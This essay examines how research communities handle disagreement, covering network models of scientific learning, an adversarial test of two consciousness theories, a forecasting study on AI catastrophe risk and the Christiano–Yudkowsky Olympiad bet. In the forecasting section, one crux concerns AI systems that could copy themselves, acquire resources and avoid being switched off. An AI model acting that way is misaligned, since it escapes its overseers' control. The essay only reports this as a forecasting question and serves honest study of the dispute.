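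The survey provides very little evidence about disputes within alignment. Only 9.3% of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field did the study. All nine average scores he gives for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were seven of them. The safety researchers disagreed strongly with the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, scoring 1.57 on average, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Christiano and Yudkowsky would both have disagreed with it too, although they have argued about alignment for years, so the question can't detect disputes like theirs.

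A study that could detect camps within alignment would have to start with questions that divide alignment researchers, such as how abrupt takeoff will be or whether governments should prohibit superintelligence. It could then check whether people who give the same answers also write together and cite each other more than chance would predict. Max Tegmark's two sides would count as camps only if they passed this second test. The analyst would have to include links in forum posts and company reports, and separate replies that build on an opponent's work from replies that attack it. Colleagues at one company write papers together because they share an office, so the analyst would also have to discard joint papers within a company before identifying camps, just as Önder and Terviö had to discard citations within a university.

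## Mathematical models of disagreement among researchers

Citation data can show that a field has divided into groups, but not whether it learns more slowly as a result. Nobody can rerun the history of macroeconomics with less hostile economists to find out, so philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of research communities. In these models, they can change one of the researchers' habits at a time and see how often the community reaches the truth.

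### Splitting researchers between two approaches

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a ruler who cared only about discovery would assign scientists to rival approaches. In his example, chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, which everyone considers the more promising method, or build models by guesswork. If each chemist simply picks the more promising method, they all use X-rays, and no one is building models if X-rays fail.

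The value of a fallback depends on how a method's chance of success grows with the number of people working on it. One of Kitcher's success curves is

chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here n is the number of researchers on the method, p is the chance it would have with unlimited researchers, and k says how quickly extra people bring the chance up towards p. The first recruits add the most. Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so their chances can simply be added together. If N researchers are available, the best number to put on the better method is

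n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are ten chemists, p is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for guesswork, and k is 0.2. The formula gives 6.3, so the ruler should put six chemists on X-rays and four on guesswork.

Kitcher's other curve rises slowly at first, because one or two people can't get far, then rises steeply and levels off. Suppose that four chemists are enough to give a method its full chance of success, two give it half that chance, and one gives it about 16% of that chance. The table shows how likely the ten chemists are to find the structure under each curve.

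| Chemists on X-rays / guesswork | First recruits add most | Slow start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 43.2% | 50.0% |
| 9 / 1 | 47.2% | 54.7% |
| 8 / 2 | 49.8% | 65.0% |
| 6 / 4 | 51.5% | 80.0% |

With either curve, four of the ten chemists should work on a method that all ten consider worse. An outsider might mistake this split for a disagreement, although the chemists agree about the odds.

No real ruler assigns scientists this way, so Kitcher asked whether scientists with selfish motives would divide themselves between the methods. He supposed that the chemists want a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. Under the first curve, if all ten use X-rays, each has a 4.3% chance of the prize, while a chemist who switched to guesswork would have a 5.4% chance. One switches, and then a second does, raising her chance from 4.6% to 4.9%. A third would lower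 hers from 5.0% to 4.5%, so the switching stops with eight chemists using X-rays and two using guesswork. This is not the best split, but it is better than having everyone use one method.

Under the slow-start curve, the same ambition keeps all ten chemists where they are. Each has a 5.0% chance, and one who left alone would have 4.7%, so the community's chance of success stays at 50% when it could be 80%. If two chemists left together, each would have 7.5%, and others would then follow until the split was six and four. Kitcher therefore saw some use in laboratory directors who can move a whole team at once.

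The slow-start case resembles Lee Smolin's complaint about string theory, since a lone theorist working on a rival approach may achieve little even if a funded group might do well. But the model can't show that physicists chose the wrong split, because nobody knows the success curves for theories of quantum gravity. Kitcher admitted that the scientists in his model know more about the odds than real ones do, and defended this as a tidied-up version of the ordinary sense that too many people are working on something. The philosopher Michael Weisberg, who criticised Kitcher's model with Ryan Muldoon, describes an alternative in *Division of Cognitive Labor*. It treats the possible approaches as a landscape whose high and low points scientists discover only by exploring it.

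Kitcher also extended his argument from methods to theories. Suppose that two theories have probabilities q₁ and q₂ of being true, which add up to 1. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If researchers divide, they gain a smaller amount, u₂, provided that one theory overcomes its problems while the other fails to. Dividing is better when

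p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

where p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems once enough people work on it. If p is 0.5 and u₂ is 60% of u₁, the left side is 0.3 × u₁. The researchers should then divide if the probabilities are 55% and 45%, but not if they are 80% and 20%. The case for dividing is also weaker when people urgently need something to act on, as central bankers did in the 1970s, because that raises u₁ relative to u₂.

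### When sharing results leads a group astray

Unlike Kitcher's chemists, who know the odds from the start, researchers usually have to learn them, and what they learn depends on what they choose to test. The philosopher Kevin Zollman adapted a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to study this problem in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

He imagines four medical researchers who know how well an old treatment works but not whether a new one is better or worse. Each uses the treatment she thinks more likely to be better, and only the new one produces useful information. The new treatment is better, but the two researchers who try it, C and D, both get disappointing results. All four agree that such a result has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

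Bayes' rule determines how far each should change her mind. It is easiest to apply to odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each disappointing result multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. D starts at 66%, so her odds are 0.66/0.34, or about 1.94. Two disappointing results reduce them to 0.86, which is a probability of 46%.

| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | After her own result only | After both results |
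|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | no result | 18% |
| B | 49% | no result | 30% |
| C | 51% | 41% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 56% | 46% |

Once they have shared their results, all four prefer the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again or discovers the mistake. If D had not heard about C's result, she would still have been at 56% and would have run another test, which might have corrected the error. The chance of two disappointing results is 16% (0.4 × 0.4), or about one in six.

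Zollman then simulated larger groups with different patterns of communication. In one group, the researchers form a circle and each sees only her two neighbours' results. In another, everyone sees all the results. The circle found the truth more often but took much longer. He also tested every possible network of three to six people, and networks with more connections were generally faster but less reliable.

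He compared the fully connected group of six with the most reliable group of that size. After a disappointing result, about four times as many people changed treatments in the fully connected group. When only one person was still testing the new treatment, the fully connected group was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round. In a sparse network, an unlucky result reaches only a few people, so someone elsewhere keeps gathering data, but good results also reach only a few people, which is why the group learns slowly.

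Stubbornness can have the same effect. In a second version of the model, from 2010, Zollman gave researchers beliefs of different strengths, which can be thought of as different numbers of imaginary past trials. Suppose two researchers both expect a new method to work 60% of the time, one as if she had seen 6 successes in 10 trials and the other as if she had seen 600 in 1,000. Both then see an unlucky batch with 40 successes in 100. The first now expects 46 successes in 110 trials, or 42%, and goes back to an old method that works half the time. The second expects 640 in 1,100, or 58%, and keeps using the new method. A group of researchers like the second can all see every result without one bad batch causing them all to abandon the new method.

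The two remedies work badly together, because stubborn researchers who also see few of their colleagues' results often fail to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", meaning a variety of approaches that lasts long enough to give each one a fair trial and then ends. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that stubbornness, garbled messages and sparse networks can all help a group in this way.

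Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the human stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea around 1980 and later won a Nobel Prize for it. If a few more researchers had stubbornly kept pursuing the idea after 1954, they might have saved decades. However, Zollman knew how the story ended, so it is a better illustration of his model than a test of it.

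### How far the result holds

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of numbers. In Zollman's version, the new method succeeded 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the circle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and had disappeared by 52.5%.

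The reason is how often a batch of data misleads researchers. A method that works 50.1% of the time averages 501 successes in 1,000 trials, but chance typically shifts the count by about 16, so the method looks worse than the old one in nearly half of all batches. If it works 52.5% of the time, it looks worse in only about one batch in twenty, and a group that shares all its results soon recovers from a misleading batch.

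The advantage of poor communication also shrinks in larger groups. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the fully connected group reached the truth 99.12% of the time and the circle 100%. The connected group took 20 rounds on average, and the circle took 1,977. Few people would wait about a hundred times as long to raise the chance of reaching the truth by less than one percentage point. Poor communication therefore helps only when the question is hard, the group is small and each round brings little data.

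Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone knows which real communities meet those conditions. They mention an experiment in which people searched for high payoffs, and less connected groups seemed to do better on the harder searches. But even for a small field with a hard question, they think there are better remedies than hiding results. Researchers can keep exploring an approach that looks slightly worse, or agree on how much data they need before they abandon it.

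More recent models have not produced a simple rule either. In *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), people with more contacts put less effort into finding things out because they expect to hear from others. Each person then has more sources who each know less, so the net effect can be positive or negative. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) studies people who act one after another and watch those before them. One effect favours sparse networks, while another favours dense ones because someone who has seen the whole sequence can better recognise when a surprising choice reflects strong evidence. A field therefore cannot assume that either more or less contact will reduce its mistakes. In the models in Zollman's *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* (2012), bringing opponents together likewise only sometimes helps them agree on the truth.

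### When people discount their opponents' evidence

In all of Zollman's networks, researchers believe the data they see from colleagues, but researchers in a feud often don't. In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), O'Connor and Weatherall had in mind the dispute over whether Lyme disease persists after a short course of antibiotics. Most doctors think it doesn't, and regard those who treat "chronic Lyme" as quacks. The doctors who treat it think their critics serve the interests of industry. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but each gives little weight to what the other reports.

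O’Connor and Weatherall kept Zollman's choice between a known method and an uncertain one, and let everybody see every result. They changed only how much people trust each other. Suppose that Ian reports evidence E, which bears on the hypothesis H that the new method is better. Jill is not sure the report is sound, so she averages over both possibilities:

new belief in H = P(H given E) × P′(E) + P(H given not-E) × P′(not-E)

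P′(E) is how likely she thinks it is, after hearing Ian's report, that E really occurred. It depends on how far apart their beliefs are:

P′(E) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

P(E) is how likely she thought E was beforehand, d is the distance between their beliefs in H, and m says how quickly distance breeds mistrust. Substituting the second formula into the first gives a simpler one:

new belief = (1 − w) × (belief if she trusted Ian fully) + w × (old belief)

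Here w is d × m, or 1 if d × m is larger than 1. Jill treats Ian's data as her own if w is 0 and ignores it if w is 1.

Suppose that one group gives the new method a 60% chance of being better and another gives it 20%, and that m is 2. Both groups agree that the new method works 60% of the time if it is better and 40% if it is worse. An optimist tries it ten times and reports seven successes, a result about five times as likely if the method is better than if it is worse. The optimists rise to 88%. If the sceptics fully trusted the report, they would rise to 56% and start testing the method themselves. But the groups started 0.4 apart, so w is 0.8, and the sceptics move only a fifth of the way, to 27%.

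The groups are now 0.61 apart, and w has reached 1. Nothing the optimists publish can change the sceptics' minds unless a run of bad results lowers the optimists' confidence. The sceptics have no reason to test a method they expect to be worse, so they stay at 27% while the optimists approach certainty. Both groups read the same study and moved towards the truth, but the optimists moved further, so the sceptics stopped listening to them.

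A small difference in initial belief can decide who gets stuck. A sceptic who began at 30% would have risen to 45% after the first study. A second, equally good study would take her just past 50%, and she would begin testing the method herself.

O’Connor and Weatherall ran 1,000 simulations for each of many combinations of parameter values. Everyone accepted the better method in 40% of runs and the worse one in 10%. The other 50% ended in polarization, meaning stable, opposing beliefs. This definition is broad, since a single permanent dissenter is enough for a run to count as polarized. O’Connor and Weatherall also warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on the parameter values chosen. The comparison with runs in which the simulated researchers fully trusted one another is more informative, because all of those runs ended in agreement, usually on the better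 method.

Permanent polarization requires m to be above 1, so that some people are too far apart to influence each other. When m was exactly 1, everyone eventually agreed, but it took two or three times as long as it did with full trust. At higher values of m, more people stayed stuck with the worse method. In another version, people took a distant colleague's report as evidence for the opposite conclusion, and even more of them ended up wrong.

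People who distrust each other over one question often disagree about others too, as Sidney Tarrow found among anthropologists. Weatherall and O’Connor later proposed an explanation for such factions. A forum post, *Comment on “Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization”*, responds that honest people who can all talk to each other should converge on the right answer, and that it is embarrassing that they don't. But in the model, it is understandable to discount the work of people one disagrees with. Jill can't inspect Ian's laboratory, and she has some reason to doubt his work if she thinks he is wrong about the main question. Discounting does harm in the model because Ian is honest and competent. If he worked for a company that published only its successes, she would be right to discount what he told her.

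### Lasting diversity and polarization

In all the models, a field can benefit when its members disagree for a while, or at least work on different things, as long as opponents still update on each other's evidence. In lasting diversity, people pursue different approaches for a long time, but a strong enough result from one group still changes minds in the other, which no longer happens in polarization.

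A stubborn researcher and a mistrustful one may behave alike for years, so the difference is easy to miss. The stubborn researcher in the earlier example started with a belief equivalent to having seen 600 successes in 1,000 trials. If the new method really worked only 40% of the time, another 1,000 trials would bring her estimate down to 50%, no matter who ran them, and she would soon give the method up. The sceptics at 27% would not change their estimate even after a million trials by optimists. The geologists who argued about the rocks of Devon were stubborn in the useful sense, since they kept revising their positions in response to their opponents' findings.

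*How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) points out that the arrangements that keep several approaches alive can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. When patients are waiting for a treatment, for example, researchers may eventually accept the right theory but too late to help some of them.

A recent model of what researchers tell each other complicates the distinction. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates chemists choosing between phlogiston and oxygen as explanations of burning. Each chemist considers both theories and has a set of predictions and a degree of confidence for each. At the start, the theories predict the same amount of gas taken up by a burning substance, but they make opposite predictions about whether the solid gains or loses mass. Eight chemists observe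 only the gas and eight observe only the mass, which goes up, as the oxygen theory predicts.

When the groups shared each theory's predictions but not their confidence in the theories, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers oxygen. When they also shared their confidence, both groups came to favour oxygen. Opponents can therefore talk regularly, update on what they hear and still hold opposing theories, if they never tell each other how well each theory has done against the evidence. Poor communication of this kind should be easier to fix than a lack of trust. Still, concluding that researchers should always share their confidence would be risky. Sharing it helped here because the mass observers had the decisive evidence, but in Zollman's example too much sharing spread a mistake.

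### Where the assumptions fail

Zollman's model and the one by O'Connor and Weatherall both assume that trials can answer the disputed question, that everyone agrees on how likely each result would be under each hypothesis, and that people report their results honestly. Kitcher's model makes a stronger assumption, that chemists can recognise the right answer as soon as someone finds it.

String theory does not meet the first assumption. Researchers have almost no evidence to update on with Bayes' rule, so even people who trusted each other completely would stay near their starting beliefs. That the dispute has lasted is therefore weak evidence that string theorists and their critics have stopped listening to each other. Kitcher's model is more useful here because it concerns how to divide researchers among approaches before anyone knows which is right. But without a recognisable success,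 there is no prize to draw theorists to a neglected approach, and their rewards depend on their colleagues' opinions.

Macroeconomists get evidence whichever theory they favour. Edward Prescott could see the recessions of the early 1980s as well as any Keynesian could. They are therefore less likely to fall into the trap in Zollman's example, where a group stops testing the better option and so never learns about it, although a government that never tries a policy won't learn how it works. Economists have more trouble with the second assumption. If a follower of Robert Lucas thought deep recessions were as likely on his theory as on the Keynesian one, then by Bayes' rule a deep recession should not change his mind at all. To a Keynesian he would look exactly like someone who ignored the evidence, but the two would be disagreeing about what it meant.

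Researchers can test some questions in alignment, such as whether a training method makes present systems more truthful, but the larger dispute is about systems that do not exist yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Quintin Pope disagree about how far results from present systems apply to future ones, so they would assign different probabilities to the same result even if they trusted each other's work. In the models, a community can also fail many times and try again, which would not be possible with what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try".

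Published results in alignment can mislead even if nobody lies, because people withhold or delay their work, as Jan Kulveit's group and OpenAI did. Companies also have commercial reasons to publish good news first. Suppose that a safety method has no effect and that half of all tests favour it by luck. If a company publishes only the favourable half, a reader who trusts every report will grow more confident in a useless method. An outsider who sees one alignment researcher discount another's results therefore can't tell from that alone whether she is polarized or properly cautious. That depends on whether she discounts them because of how the other researcher produced and selected them or because of what the other researcher believes.

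## Tests and bets agreed between opponents

Opponents can help outsiders tell caution from mistrust by designing a study together. In an adversarial collaboration, they agree on a method and state their predictions in advance, so a loser who later rejects the method has to explain why she accepted it. A bet takes less work, since the opponents only need an event they disagree about.

### Two theories of consciousness

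Researchers have many theories of how the brain produces conscious experience and no agreed way to choose between them. The evidence for a theory has often depended on which methods a team picked, so the Cogitate Consortium asked supporters of two prominent theories to agree on one experiment. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*.

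According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, in a way that its separate parts can't account for. Its supporters think the relevant network is mostly at the back of the cortex. In global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, in a sudden burst called ignition. Its supporters give a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front. The core ideas of both theories are hard to test directly, so the consortium tested their predictions about where and when the brain should be active.

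The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and watched for particular targets. The teams scanned 120 people with a machine that locates brain activity precisely and 102 with one that tracks its timing, and recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 34 epilepsy patients. The theorists helped to design the study but did not collect or analyse the data. For the scans, the teams tuned their methods on a third of the data and reported results from the rest.

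| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | At the back, and the front adds nothing | At the front as well | The kind of image was detectable in both places, but its orientation clearly only at the back |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image, at the back | A burst at the front when the image appears and another when it goes | Some lasting activity at the back; at the front, a burst only when the image appeared |
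| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The front with visual areas, briefly | Neither pattern, on the agreed measure |

The workspace theory did worst on timing. None of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pair of bursts. The electrodes can't have been too insensitive, because many of them picked up a strong response when the same images appeared, and the same analysis found paired bursts in visual areas. A looser search found one electrode at the front with two bursts, but they came earlier than predicted. The missing second burst is a problem for the theory because the person notices that the image has gone, which the workspace should have registered.

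Integrated information theory's main failed prediction was about synchrony. Areas at the back of the brain synchronised only briefly and at lower frequencies than the theory predicted. The theory's supporters can fairly reply that only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for this test, compared with 472 at the front. An exploratory measure found brief links between the front and visual areas, as the workspace theory predicts, but the agreed measure did not.

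The passes mean less than the failures, because a theory passed if the pattern it predicted appeared for any one feature of the image. Integrated information theory passed on timing although only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long the image was shown. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even when the person was still looking at the face.

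Ferrante and colleagues gave no overall verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. They let the theorists add their own interpretations, and according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later assessment, supporters of the workspace theory also published their own reading of the data. The two sides had agreed on what would count as a failure, and so on which way each result should move people's beliefs, but not on how far. A theorist can give up a claim about the prefrontal cortex and keep the idea of a workspace, as the consortium had acknowledged.

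It is also hard to find a test that matters to everyone. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a separate collaboration, INTREPID, explains that theories in a young field often try to explain different things. An experiment for which they can all make predictions may therefore test something peripheral to each. If a theorist had to add extra assumptions to produce a prediction, its failure is only weak evidence against the theory.

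### The pseudoscience letter

The consortium presented its first results at a conference in New York in June 2023. At the same event, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, a supporter of integrated information theory, conceded a bet he had made with the philosopher David Chalmers in 1998. Koch had bet a case of wine that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years.

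That September more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news reports that presented it as a leading theory, and argued that the experiment had tested only predictions made by some of its theorists, which did not follow from the theory's core ideas. They also disliked some of its implications, such as the possibility that very simple systems are conscious. The letter was boundary work, an attempt to define what counts as science, and several of the signatories had a stake in the result because they favoured rival theories.

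The *Nature* article supports part of their complaint, since the consortium tested claims about the brain instead of the theory's mathematical core. But the consortium tested the workspace theory in the same way, so by that standard both theories would be pseudoscience. The consortium also judged that the failed prediction about lasting synchrony challenged a central claim of integrated information theory, that a network's activity and connections determine what a person experiences. The theory's supporters had therefore risked something. It is fairer to ask whether they will ever treat such a failure as a reason to abandon the theory than to ask whether they are doing science.

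Chalmers, who also took part in the consortium, thought the theory had many problems but compared using the word "pseudoscience" to dropping a nuclear bomb in a regional dispute. The argument was still going in 2025, when *Nature Neuroscience* published a restatement of the charge and a reply from the theory's supporters.

The test did not end the feud, and publicity about it set off the angriest episode. But most of the attackers had not taken part in the experiment, and the opponents who designed it kept working together. Koch and Giulio Tononi, who created integrated information theory, signed the *Nature* article alongside Stanislas Dehaene, a leading supporter of the workspace theory. Koch and Tononi also worked with Lionel Naccache, another workspace theorist, on *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and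 colleagues, 2026), a plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice. The collaboration seems to have improved relations between the two camps that took part, but it gave people whose theories it left out a new grievance.

### Forecasters who disagree about AI risk

Because nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagree about it to look for earlier events that ought to change their minds. The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and the institute published an account of it in 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

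It had 22 participants, eleven sceptical and eleven concerned. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events a year or two ahead, and the other two were experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that also paid for the project, recommended many of them. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held video calls in pairs, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

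At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse with no recovery. The median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

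Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each side could state the other's main arguments much as the other side did. Definitions explain only some of it, because the medians were still 1% and 32% when the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity, which doesn't require killing the last survivors.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. In principle, one good crux can account for a large disagreement. Suppose that Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would put it at 90% if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and below 1% otherwise. They differ only because Alice gives that transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. In 2030 they will know whether the transformation happened, and from then on they will nearly agree about the risk.

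The project found nothing like this. The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Learning the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%. The table gives the median answers for this question and four others.

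| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds all three abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
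| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |

A finding by METR would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but only to 1%. Each group's most informative question was about people on its own side. For the concerned participants, it was whether five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would become less worried. For the sceptics, it was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Learning whether the alignment researchers had become less worried would not change the median sceptic's estimate.

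This looks like the behaviour of camps, but it may also be sensible. If people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something important. Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation is more likely than social pressure, though they can't tell the two apart from their data. Either way, such a crux is of limited use to an outsider, who still doesn't know what evidence would persuade the trusted people.

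The 5% figure is also less damning than it seems. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will soon be at 1%. A sceptic who expects to stay sceptical may be open to evidence but not expect to see it. A better test of her openness is how much she says she would change her estimate if the unlikely thing happened. By that test, the sceptics were willing to change their estimates, but not by much.

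The two groups differed much less about the distant future. The concerned group's median probability of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work. But when the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived.

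Rosenberg and colleagues also report that the concerned group trusted long theoretical arguments more. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about what this meant. One said that it is a difference in worldview only if the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects, and that otherwise it might be special pleading. Another suggested that predicting a break with history takes a longer argument than predicting more of the same. The first reader answered that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable, and that failing to persuade people chosen for their good judgement is a very bad sign. This is a strong point, but the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next two years or less, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to questions about 2100.

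Most of the cruxes have a deadline in 2030, so as of October 2026 one could be settled only if the event in question had already happened. No major powers have officially gone to war with each other, and experts have not agreed on a solution to alignment, but both could still happen before the deadline. The METR question requires a conclusion about three abilities together, so an alarming incident involving only one of them would not settle it.

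In the institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022, superforecasters expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, in 2035. Experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an unsigned secondary account, a follow-up found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to progress on AI benchmarks that then occurred. These results are a reason to trust superforecasters less about how fast AI will improve. They are weaker evidence about forecasts of catastrophe, because the 2023 participants treated most questions about what AI could do as weak cruxes. For example, if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be 0.12% instead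 of 0.10%.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had picked the same contest for a bet. They had spent a long time in 2021 looking for a bet that would bear on their dispute about takeoff speed, and Christiano posted the terms in February 2022 as *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 Olympiad would be able to win gold in it, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that such an AI would solve the hardest problem.

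They staked reputation instead of money. Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit of epistemic credit" if he won. A bit is a factor of two, and Yudkowsky had thought an AI gold at least twice as likely as Christiano had. A reader who had trusted both men equally should move to trusting Yudkowsky's view about two to one. If no AI had won gold, the reader should have moved only slightly towards Christiano, because his 92% for that outcome was just 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano therefore had a good chance of a tiny gain and a small chance of a larger loss. That was fair, but it meant people would have learned almost nothing from the outcome he thought most likely. One reader proposed choosing a lower rank in the contest, which Yudkowsky would expect an AI to reach and Christiano wouldn't.

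The wording was ambiguous because in the original conversation both men had sometimes said "the end of 2025" instead of the 2025 contest. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market that people used to follow the bet, had the same ambiguity. Christiano commented on the market that he had been predicting an AI built before the contest, and that Yudkowsky had offered no definition of his own.

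Yudkowsky won the bet. On 19 July 2025 an OpenAI researcher announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. According to the announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model worked under the same rules as the students, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet. Two days later Google DeepMind reported a gold-level score, which the contest's own graders had confirmed.

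Christiano's other forecast narrowly held up. Both systems solved five of the six problems in 2025 and failed on the sixth, which was the hardest. A year earlier, a DeepMind system had solved the sixth problem but not the third. Under Christiano's rules, the third problem counted as the hardest instead of the sixth whenever the third was about combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and the sixth was about algebra, as in 2024. He would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing each contest, but thought it better to commit to a procedure. Without that exception, he would probably have lost both forecasts.

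Before he lost the bet, Christiano had said that an AI winning Olympiad gold would be significant evidence that powerful AI was coming sooner, and might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He thought it would also be some evidence for a more abrupt takeoff. In 2026 a commenter wrote that Christiano had become less confident in a slow takeoff, but did not say whether the bet was the cause. Yudkowsky restated his case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* two months after the result, and that case does not depend on how soon machines became good at contest mathematics.

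The bet was a good test of who could better judge the pace of progress in one skill, but it revealed little about the main dispute, because a machine can win at mathematics years before a slow takeoff or shortly before a fast one. To learn more, the two men would have needed many bets, including some about what happens to the economy once AI can do most research. They had found it hard to agree on even one, partly because they expected much the same events over the next few years and differed mainly about what would come afterwards.

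Michael Vassar, who took the losing side of a separate Olympiad bet described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, asked his opponent how anyone could turn winning such bets into "people actually updating". Christiano in effect answered this by writing down the update before the result. He did so more precisely than the theorists in the Cogitate study, but his test was much less important.

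### A list of agreed points

In 2025 another pair of opponents tried to find out what they already agreed on. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

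The exchange began when the *AI 2027* side criticized six of their opponents' claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including that advanced AI would spread slowly through the economy and that people could control it without aligning it. Kapoor and Narayanan then argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that middle ground was hard to find, and that someone committed to one worldview has trouble understanding the other.

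A few months later, the two sides wrote an article together, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It begins with a short statement of each view that the other side was willing to sign. Both sides agree that alignment is an unsolved problem, that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, and that companies should be more open and accept outside audits. They also agree that AI will remain a normal technology until a much stronger kind arrives, and that this stronger kind would not be normal if it arrived soon.

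That last agreement is the most useful because it isolates the question of whether such AI is near. It also makes the two manifestos look less opposed than their titles suggest, since each describes what its authors expect under an assumption the other side rejects. But neither side gave up its forecast, and the authors chose which points to include. They would have learned more about each other by also stating what each side expected to see by a given date, as the forecasting project did.

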